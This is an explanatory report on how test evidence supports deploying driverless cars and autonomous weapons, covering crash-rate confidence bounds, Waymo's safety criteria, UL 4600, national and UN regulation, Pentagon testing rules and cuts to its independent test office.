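When companies publish no mileage, researchers can still compare types of crash, as Jang did for all companies in the federal data from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The driverless share was 19% to 56% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times it was hit from behind. The ratio was similar when the dominant operator was excluded, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0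 to 0.45.

This suggests that other companies' cars also tend to be the ones that are hit. It doesn't show how often they crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS considered reportable, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate because it lacked matching mileage data.

### A record that came after the decision

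Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about the safety of the cars it has already deployed, but little of that record existed when the company opened its service. In 2020, when Waymo began driving the public around Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 miles there without a human driver. By Waymo's benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safe.

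By the end of 2023, the driverless total was only about 10 million miles. At the current benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, even a fleet with no serious crashes would need about 14 million miles to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's fleet passed that distance in 2024, four years after the first public rides. Waymo treats the crash record as a check after deployment and uses a separate process to decide whether each new software version is ready.

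## How test evidence becomes a decision to deploy vehicles

A developer has to decide whether to release a new software version long before that version has driven enough on roads to show that it is safe. No other single source of evidence is enough. Supervised road tests are too short, track tests don't show how often emergencies occur, simulated crash rates depend on the simulator's accuracy, and results from earlier versions may not apply to the new one. Developers therefore combine these sources in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

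### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to release version 5.2 of its driving software for use in a few districts of one city, in daylight and dry weather. Its main claim is that the cars will pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. Engineers divide this claim into sub-claims, and for each one they provide evidence and list reasons it might be false. The numbers below are invented, and the bounds have 95% confidence.

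| Sub-claim | Estimate | Judgement | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes stay below 2 per million miles | 0.6 in simulation; below 7.5 from 400,000 road miles without one | The real rate is at most about three times the simulated one | Real pedestrians react differently from simulated ones |
| The car handles known emergencies | At least 95% passed, from 60 track tests without a failure | The staged emergencies resemble real ones | The software fails in cases very similar to those it passed |
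| Unforeseen situations are rare | 0.5% of unusual events are of a new type | New types are seldom dangerous, and the mix of events won't change | A flood or a power cut |
| Staff can stop the fleet in time | At least 86% of the time, from 20 successful drills | Drills resemble real incidents | Nobody notices the problem |

The road miles in the first row can't support the claim by themselves, since 7.5 is well above the limit of 2. The simulated rate is low enough, but only if the simulator is off by no more than a factor of about three. The road miles barely test that assumption, because a car with exactly 2 injury crashes per million miles has a 45% chance of driving 400,000 miles without one. Engineers also have to judge from reconstructions whether the car would have crashed if a safety driver hadn't taken over. The decision therefore depends mostly on how much someone trusts the simulator,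 even though both numbers in the row come from test results.

Doubts also add up. If an assessor is 90% confident in each of the four judgements, and the top claim needs all of them, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 60%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, the assessor would need to be almost 99% confident in each judgement.

The limit of 2 injury crashes per million miles is a choice. Under the standard ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, developers can derive a limit from accident statistics, from the criteria for comparable established systems, or from an analysis of whether they could feasibly reduce the risk further. They then turn the limit into a validation target, which specifies a test and what counts as passing. For this limit, the target could be 1.5 million road miles without an injury crash.

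Full safety cases cover the company as well as the vehicle. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates a process argument, about the company's capabilities, from a product argument, about the vehicle. The product argument has to address the remaining risk in both known and unknown scenarios.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, lists the company's own twelve criteria. Waymo applies them to a specific combination of software, hardware, vehicle and service.

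| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets for hazards |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do | For example, a matrix of possibility and impact |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each requirement | A measurable check for each requirement |
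| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference driver, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | An adjusted human crash rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in driving | Minimum scores and target rates |
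| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
| High severity | Scenarios with a high potential for injury, and how often new ones turn up | Minimum coverage and proficiency |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm | A decision on every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A "very low" risk level, with deadlines for anything above it |
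| Field safety | New problems in service | Continuous review, with power to suspend the service |

Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measures to use. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a result. But outsiders can't tell how strict the targets are or how narrowly a release met them.

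Predicted collision risk is the deployment criterion closest to a failure rate. Waymo estimates it from crashes and near misses in testing and earlier service, along with simulations of what would have happened otherwise, so the estimate depends partly on uncertain reconstructions.

To assess collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with reference drivers, one of which is a model of an unimpaired person who is watching the hazard. This is a stricter comparison than the average human driver. Waymo grades the software on groups of scenarios, so it can pass a group even if it does worse than the reference driver in some of them.

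Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total of such different risks isn't currently achievable, and that no criterion takes formal priority over the others. Even so, single events have blocked releases.

The expert in charge of each method reports the results and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision. All of them work for Waymo, as do the people who check the safety case, although Waymo keeps those checkers separate from the people who run the tests.

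The Safety Board also decides how many miles the fleet may drive, and where. In the invented example, the company's road miles ruled out only rates above 7.5 injury crashes per million miles. A first stage of the release limited to 100,000 miles would therefore be expected to produce at most 0.75 injury crashes. Those miles then serve as evidence for the next stage.

Waymo's crash record suggests that no version with a high crash rate has stayed in use for long under this process. The record is weaker evidence that the process catches individual faults. Waymo says it applies the criteria to safety-relevant updates, so the August 2025 release presumably met them, including the criterion on traffic rules. After that release, some cars drove past stopped school buses. Outsiders could judge the process better if Waymo published its predicted crash rate before each release and later compared it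 with the actual rate. Liu and colleagues find that companies generally disclose little about their test procedures and that no systematic programme of third-party testing exists.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a standard for building and evaluating safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, developed it with Koopman. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the standard's extension to trucks.

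Waymo's criteria concern the results for a particular release, while UL 4600 concerns the quality of the safety argument. UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should address, and design teams have to add whatever else matters for their vehicle and its operational design domain. It does not specify an acceptable crash rate. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". A reviewer applying this approach to the small safety case above would ask what supports the factor of three and whether the drills included a power cut, but would still have to decide whether the answers were good enough.

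### How regulators use the evidence

Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must submit a safety case, run a safety management system that auditors check, and report on the cars' performance after release. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, and may demand demonstrations or more tests. The draft set no quantitative performance thresholds, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under one requirement, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Testing cannot prove that a system meets this requirement, so the authority has to decide how much evidence is enough.

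An authority's own tests can't establish a low crash rate either. Thirty track tests in a row without a failure would show only that the car passes at least 90% of such tests. But the authority can use its tests to check whether the manufacturer's results are reliable. If one in ten of those results were wrong, repeating 30 chosen at random would expose at least one error 96% of the time.

The UN standard of a competent and careful human driver also gives manufacturers much discretion in how they apply it. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the rules, proposes that manufacturers explain their approach, which can be to compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both. Two cars could therefore meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare.

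The UN forum approved the rules in two forms. One is a global technical regulation, which each country decides how to put into national law. China said during drafting that its version would be more detailed, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The other is Regulation No. 185, under a separate agreement that lets countries recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June 2026 that the new framework would take effect much sooner, in about a month.

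The European Union already requires type approval, meaning an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the procedures and technical specifications for fully automated vehicles. As with automated parking, passing a scenario test doesn't establish how often the vehicle will fail.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation from June, proposes ten principles for judging this, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards early. The Department considered a numerical target, for example a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but did not include one. It expects deployments to be too small for statistically significant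 results in the short to medium term. British crash data are also unreliable in some areas, and the cars' crash figures would be available only after the decision.

The Department proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour instead. British agencies have adapted a framework used to assess driving examiners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for automated lane keeping, based on how well someone must drive to enter examiner training.

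The Department reasons that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. Inferring safety from behaviour is much better founded for people. An hour without an error at 25 miles per hour rules out only error rates above about one in eight miles, and examiners infer the rest from long experience of human drivers. A car could drive perfectly for that hour and still have a fault that no person has, such as a detector that recognises stop signs only by their shade of red.

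In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft, including on any conflicts with American standards. Federal law requires those standards to be specific and objective, and a rule based on safety cases doesn't meet that requirement. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't adopt the UN text.

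NHTSA therefore regulates mostly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In March 2026 it sought approval to continue its crash reporting for another three years, with simpler requirements (NHTSA, 2026). This system lets companies accumulate the miles of driving that British and European authorities lack, but other road users bear the risk in the meantime.

### Whether safer on average is safe enough

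Some people would release driverless cars as soon as they are safer than human drivers on average. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the best-known version of this view to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that 10% safer is enough. Supporters argue that delay would lead to preventable deaths. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet 10% safer than human drivers would prevent about one death per billion miles it drove in their place.

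By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take about 51 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet 10% safer than human drivers is safer at all. Anyone who would accept a 10% improvement therefore has to release the cars based on a prediction, and a 10% error in the simulator or the human benchmark could reverse the result.

The choice of benchmark can also hide whether the software itself makes driving safer. In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical examples, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The same cars would be even safer with people driving them. To detect this, testers need to compare the automated cars with equally well-equipped cars driven by people. Koopman also warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, such as counting only crashes in which their car was more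 than half at fault.

Koopman and Widen, a law professor, agree that autonomous cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but they think developers should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, and so succeeds when judged by its average death rate, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses.

A rule against added risk for any group requires testers to measure each group's risk separately. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, of which 0.34 involve pedestrians. A fleet would need to drive 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers overall, and 8.7 million miles without a pedestrian injury crash to show that it was no worse for pedestrians. Testing more groups also makes a good fleet more likely to fail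 by chance. A fleet with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten only about a third of the time.

Waymo's record already meets this standard for pedestrians as a whole. For children near school buses or people in wheelchairs, testers would need human crash rates and mileage in comparable situations, which are much harder to obtain.

A strict version of the rule could lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting it would protect those pedestrians, but 900 more people would die overall. Regulators also have to decide which groups count, because almost any fleet will look worse than human drivers for some group if they define groups narrowly enough. Under the British draft, which is more flexible, developers are to avoid a "disproportionate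 increase in risk to any group".

Koopman and Widen's other main requirement is that the software should not drive negligently, meaning with less care than a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. A low crash rate is no defence under this standard. If a fleet cuts pedestrian deaths by 90% but causes all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs, each of them results from driving that would be negligent if a person did it. Testers therefore have to examine what the car did in each incident and check directly whether it obeys traffic rules, including when nobody is hurt.

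Waymo's school-bus violations would each count as a failure under a rule against negligent driving, but they don't affect a comparison of injury rates because Waymo reported no collisions in the related recall. Showing with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses would take 2,995 encounters without a violation.

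## How armed forces test autonomous weapons

The US military does more of its checking before release than American regulators do for driverless cars. Those regulators mostly leave testing to the carmakers and step in after release. The military's own testers try out a new weapon before most troops receive it, lawyers review it, and senior officials must approve many of the weapons that choose their own targets. The rules are public, so the process is unusually well documented.

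### From component tests to operational tests

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks any it finds, without further instructions. Engineers first test the parts separately, showing the recognition software thousands of stored images and running the motor, radio and fuze on a bench. These trials are cheap, so engineers can run many, but an attack only works if every step does. If an attack has four steps (launch, search, recognition and hit), 59 trials of each step without failure show, with 95% confidence, that the step is at least 95% reliable. If the steps fail independently, the four results together support a reliability of only about 81% for the whole attack. The confidence is also lower, because four bounds that are each right 95% of the time may all be right only 80% of the time. Fifty-nine complete attacks without failure would show,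 with 95% confidence, that the whole attack is at least 95% reliable. They could also reveal faults that no bench test would, such as images that blur when the drone turns.

Complete weapons go through three kinds of test, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests to get feedback on the design before production starts. The government runs operational tests to see whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, traditionally with the first small production batch. The government also runs live-fire tests to check how well the weapon destroys its targets and survives attack.

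In a developmental test, a drone might fly over a range with parked tanks and lorries while engineers record what its software detects. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers would launch it against an opposing unit that hides its tanks, sets out decoys and jams radio signals.

No range is big enough for a whole battle, so testers also mix real and simulated forces, a method called live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people with real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means forces that a computer controls. The drone could fly over an empty range while its computer receives data about 200 simulated vehicles. This tests the aircraft and its decisions, but not whether the camera can distinguish a tank from a lorry. The Michigan group's track tests with virtual cars have the same limitation.

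### What the directive requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires developmental and operational tests of both in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, repeatedly check how well the weapon resists cyberattacks and, if it uses AI, confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

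The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence", and the standard of evidence depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. One official is responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains no such thresholds, maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. A plan with 60 trials and a plan with 3,000 could therefore both comply if the reviewers accepted them.

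Quick reprogramming lets the military correct a fault or respond to a new decoy, but each change creates a version with no track record. Testers then have to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The Pentagon's operational test office can order more tests for any new operating state. If the military needs an update within days, most of the evidence that it didn't make the system worse will probably come from simulation.

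The tank-hunting drone would also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that there are plans to establish the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They also check that it is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask an operator if it can't. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the officials check the test results and confirm that someone will monitor the weapon in service. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

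Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The exemption depends on both what a weapon can do and how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves but leave the final decision to attack to an operator.

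If the Army made a soldier approve each of the drone's targets, it could avoid the senior review, but it would still have to test the drone and the soldier together. Suppose one in 100 of the drone's proposed targets is wrong, and soldiers in a quiet test reject nine in ten of these. One proposal in 1,000 then leads to a wrong attack. If soldiers under fire catch only half the errors, one proposal in 200 does, which is five times as many. A test with relaxed operators could therefore make the weapon look much safer than it is in combat.

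An operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. Just Security asks what should happen if that formation scatters before a swarm of drones arrives. A drone that follows one of the tanks into a village might be attacking the target the operator chose or selecting a new one. Someone has to decide which it is before testers can record the attack as a success or a failure.

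The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's testing requirements still apply, because they are in a separate section that the waiver doesn't cover.

### Legal review

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon also needs a legal review before the military acquires or modifies it. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers do a preliminary review before development and another before fielding. They consider American and international law, especially the law of war. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States hasn't joined the protocol and reviews weapons under its own rules. In Britain, which has joined, military lawyers do the reviews.

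The law of war prohibits weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target, but it doesn't set a permitted error rate. Lawyers therefore depend on testers to measure what share of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong thing. That share rises where valid targets are rare, so a legal review based on tests with many targets would be of little use where there are few.

### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The deadline fell in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to the rules. Congress may add rules of its own. A Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026, according to the Arms Control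 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The White House wants military AI to be reliable and robust. Its definition of reliability is much like the usual one and applies "under given conditions". Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can put a bound on reliability but not on robustness, because nobody can list all the conditions outside the intended ones or say how often each will occur. They can only show that the weapon worked in the unusual conditions they tried.

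The memorandum also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Some of those methods may remain classified.

### What the 2025 guidebook recommends

The US Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing covers 13 challenges, including vague requirements, poor data, too few skilled people, systems that learn in service and missions that change. Removing the operator moves much of the responsibility for safety to the people who design, build and test the weapon. The Department acknowledges that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are still immature. This is a particular problem for semi-autonomous weapons, whose safety depends on that interaction.

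The Department warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" when testers can't see how an AI component reaches its decisions. It recommends several ways to learn more from each test or limit the harm from failures.

Cognitive instrumentation means recording what the system perceived and why it acted, as well as what it did. If a drone ignores a school bus, the record might show that it recognised the bus, or that it never detected it. The trial counts as a success either way, but failing to detect the bus is a warning. Testers can also search automatically for the points at which behaviour changes suddenly, and ask a separate team to try to fool the weapon. These methods help testers find faults, but don't show how often the faults they miss will occur.

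Assurance cases are structured arguments like carmakers' safety cases, but the main claim may also be that the weapon can complete its mission. Task-based certification means approving a system for one task at a time, as an instructor might clear a trainee pilot for day flights before night flights.

Runtime assurance means adding a safety monitor, like those for driverless cars, that takes over if the main software is about to break a rule. This works well for limits on place and time. Suppose a drone built to attack tanks wrongly attacks one in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes. If it searches a town with 2,000 such vehicles, it will attack two of them on average. If the monitor keeps it to a stretch of road with 100, the average falls to 0.1. The monitor gives the drone fewer chances to make a mistake, but doesn't make it better at recognising tanks. Nor can the monitor check whether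 an object is a tank unless it has its own recognition system, which would need the same kind of testing.

### Designed experiments

Even with these methods, a full operational trial may use up a weapon, a target and a day on the range, so testers try to learn as much as possible from each one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) says that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre, provides analysis for the operational test office. The institute's statisticians have long promoted designed experiments and methods for combining data from different tests.

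In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose they want to know how the drone's performance depends on five conditions: day or night, moving or parked tanks, decoys or none, jamming or none, and open or wooded ground. There are 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and the testers try each one once. Sixteen trials are at night and 16 by day, with the other four conditions balanced within each group, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of darkness. The testers can use the same 32 trials to compare 16 with 16 for each of the other conditions.

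If the testers instead changed one condition at a time from a standard case, they would need six groups of 16, or 96 trials, for the same precision. They would also never test two changes together, so they could fail to discover that a drone copes with darkness and with decoys separately but not with decoys in the dark.

Thirty-two trials are enough to find large weaknesses but not to establish high reliability. If a drone succeeds in 15 of 16 trials without decoys and 10 of 16 with them, the difference is 31 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 58. The overall success rate of 78% doesn't show how the drone would perform in war, because the testers chose to use decoys in half the trials. At the same success rates with and without decoys, the drone would succeed in about 91% of engagements if an enemy used decoys in one in ten, and about 66% if it used them in nine in ten.

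Testers can learn more by measuring how well each trial went, instead of only recording success or failure. Suppose a drone fails a trial if it misses a tank by more than 3 metres. In 32 trials it never fails, and it misses by 1 metre on average, with a standard deviation of half a metre. From the absence of failures alone, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 9%. If the misses follow a normal distribution, 3 metres is four standard deviations above the average, and the drone will miss by more than that about three times in 100,000. But this second estimate covers only ordinary aiming errors. It leaves out the chance that the drone locks onto a tractor instead, which testers cannot estimate from the spread of its misses around tanks.

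### What pooling assumes

Testers usually have more developmental trials than operational ones, and more simulated trials than either. Combining them can make a system look much more reliable. Suppose the drone completes 80 developmental attacks and 20 operational ones without a failure. The table shows how the result depends on how much weight each developmental trial is given.

| Weight of each developmental trial | Equivalent operational trials | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
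|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 86% |
| A quarter | 40 | 93% |
| A half | 60 | 95% |
| Full | 100 | 97% |

Giving full weight to trials run by the drone's engineers assumes that it is as likely to fail in those trials as when soldiers use it against an active opponent. That seems unlikely, and 20 operational trials are too few to check the assumption. A drone that fails in one operational attack in ten still has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a failure. The testers could then claim 97% reliability for a weapon that is only 90% reliable in operational conditions.

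Statisticians can let the failure rate differ between the two kinds of test and estimate the size of the difference from earlier weapons that went through both. This is better than choosing a weight by intuition, but it assumes that the new weapon resembles the earlier ones. That assumption is easier to defend for an armoured vehicle's engine than for a new neural network. Engineers also fix faults between tests, and testers who then drop the old failures from the count are assuming that the fixes worked.

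Before testers use a simulation model as evidence, engineers verify and validate it, and an official then has to accredit it, or certify that it is acceptable for a particular purpose. A model of a drone's flight might be accurate enough to predict whether the drone can reach a target in strong wind, but that wouldn't justify using the model to test target recognition.

Accreditation is a judgement about whether the model is good enough, and it may rest on few real trials. If testers compare the model with 20 real flights in light wind and then use it for 10,000 simulated flights in storms, all their evidence about storms is simulated. Testers could measure the model's average error by pairing real and simulated trials, as Luo and colleagues did with cars, but only in the conditions that the real flights covered.

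### What published trials show

Armed forces publish few trial counts for weapons that choose their own targets, but some exist for related systems. According to the US Missile Defense Agency, the interceptors of THAAD, an American missile defence system, hit their targets in all 16 intercept tests between 2006 and 2019. A crew authorises the launch, and the interceptor then homes in by itself. Sixteen successes in 16 tests show a reliability of at least 83% at 95% confidence, and a miss in a seventeenth test would have lowered that to 75%. The tests differed in their targets and conditions, so the 83% bound applies to the mix of tests the agency chose.

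A second example is closer to full autonomy, though it wasn't a weapon test. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew a modified F-16 fighter under the control of AI programs, including in mock dogfights against a human pilot. DARPA reported 21 test flights and said that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Even if they had never had to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% per flight.

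That bound also assumes that the software stayed the same, but engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights. If the final version flew only once, its record is almost no evidence of reliability, since even a program that works only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single flight. The flights are good evidence that AI can control a fighter in close combat, but very weak evidence about how often it would fail.

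Combat produces many more engagements than field trials do, but outsiders often can't tell what a weapon did by itself. Some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer disagrees, according to Just Security. Without knowing whether a person or the software chose the targets, nobody can use those attacks to estimate how often the software chooses correctly.

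### Fewer testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation provides an independent check on these tests. It approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. It had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. The order left it with 30, which later rose to 45. GAO's figures show that the land warfare group went from 19 posts to 4, then up to 5.

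The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in the 2025 fiscal year compared with 265 the year before, but the number of programmes per post has risen from about two to almost four. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completion of testing or cancellation, so the shorter list doesn't by itself show that risky weapons escaped attention. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to data from earlier tests for about two months, which would have made it harder to combine old and new trials.

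Oversight is thinnest for programmes on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests on every track, but if the office does not oversee a programme, the service running it may be the only judge of its own tests. Defense News notes that GAO found a greater risk of undetected problems but did not confirm that any had reached troops.

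In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, with uses that included identifying targets and processing surveillance data. Officials on six of the projects said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Finding risks is one purpose of testing, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign, and the teams on the other four projects may have looked less hard. More worryingly, three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

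The ten projects are a small part of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey can't show how common these gaps are. The division that helps projects apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

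### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that slow procurement is itself dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Troops who wait years for a well-tested weapon have to fight without it, and the enemy may have changed tactics by the time it arrives. GAO's figures support part of this argument. In 2025 the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. But GAO has also found that testing often gets the blame for delays that began with unrealistic plans. It recommends involving testers earlier and testing repeatedly during development, which could save time without giving up evidence.

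The argument for speed is stronger for some failures than for others. If a cheap drone misses a tank, the army has lost a drone and can send another. If it attacks an ambulance or its own side, sending another doesn't repair the harm. It would therefore make sense to accept fewer trials to show that the drone hits most tanks than to show that it doesn't attack other vehicles. Testing the second claim needn't be slow or expensive, because an unarmed drone can fly past hundreds of vehicles in a day and be reused, though testers would have to vary the vehicles, light and surroundings.

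Pressure to move quickly is growing. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and an internal memo calls for it to reach initial capability by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic held that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January AI strategy had already called for models free of company usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. In June, the White House told agencies to ensure that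 no company could disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on.

Anthropic made a claim about reliability, while the Pentagon was mainly concerned with who should decide how the military uses a model. Neither supported its position with a failure rate for a defined task. Anthropic's claim was about general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover specialised weapons such as Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks radar transmitters. A radar transmitter is much easier to recognise than a tank among civilian vehicles, and testers can measure how well the Harpy recognises one. They could also measure Claude's performance on a defined targeting task, but they would have to repeat much of the work with each new model.

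## What carries over between road vehicles and weapons

Testers use the same formula to calculate a confidence bound for a driverless taxi and for a drone that hunts tanks, but they have very different evidence to put into it. The table compares Waymo's fleet with American autonomous weapons because both are unusually well documented.

| | Driverless cars | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Routine exposure | About 17 million miles a month | Range trials, then bursts of combat |
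| Stability of the operational profile | Changes with seasons and new cities | An enemy changes it on purpose |
| Human benchmark | Police and insurance records, with known gaps | Few published error rates for soldiers |
| Definition of failure | Injury, airbag deployment or contact | Depends partly on what the commander intended |
| Truth about outcomes | Usually known within days | Often unknown, especially in enemy territory |
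| Public reporting | Crashes by law, mileage by choice | Mostly secret |
| Independence of the tester | Companies test their own cars | A separate government office, now much smaller |
| Who bears the risk | Passengers and other road users | Troops on both sides and civilians nearby |

Weapons have an advantage over road vehicles only in the independence of the tester. They lack a human benchmark, which may soon matter in law. A Senate bill from March 2026 would restrict autonomous lethal force. According to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), officials could use certain waivers only with evidence that the AI's error rate is no higher than the documented human rate. If the human rate were 1%, 299 engagements in a row without an error would be enough to show this at 95% confidence. Documenting the human rate would be harder, because armed forces investigate mistaken engagements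 one by one and seldom publish how many engagements were correct.

States could be more open about testing without giving away much. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* proposes that states publish how they assess AI-enabled weapons but keep the technical details secret. Outsiders could then judge the process but not calculate a failure rate. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, warns that developers will hide failed tests if every failure brings calls to cancel the project.

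### When an enemy chooses the conditions

Most people on the road want to avoid a crash, and they brake or swerve when a driverless car makes a mistake. Few try to make the car fail, though two hackers showed in 2015 that they could take over the steering and brakes of some cars remotely. An enemy, by contrast, looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then creates more of them.

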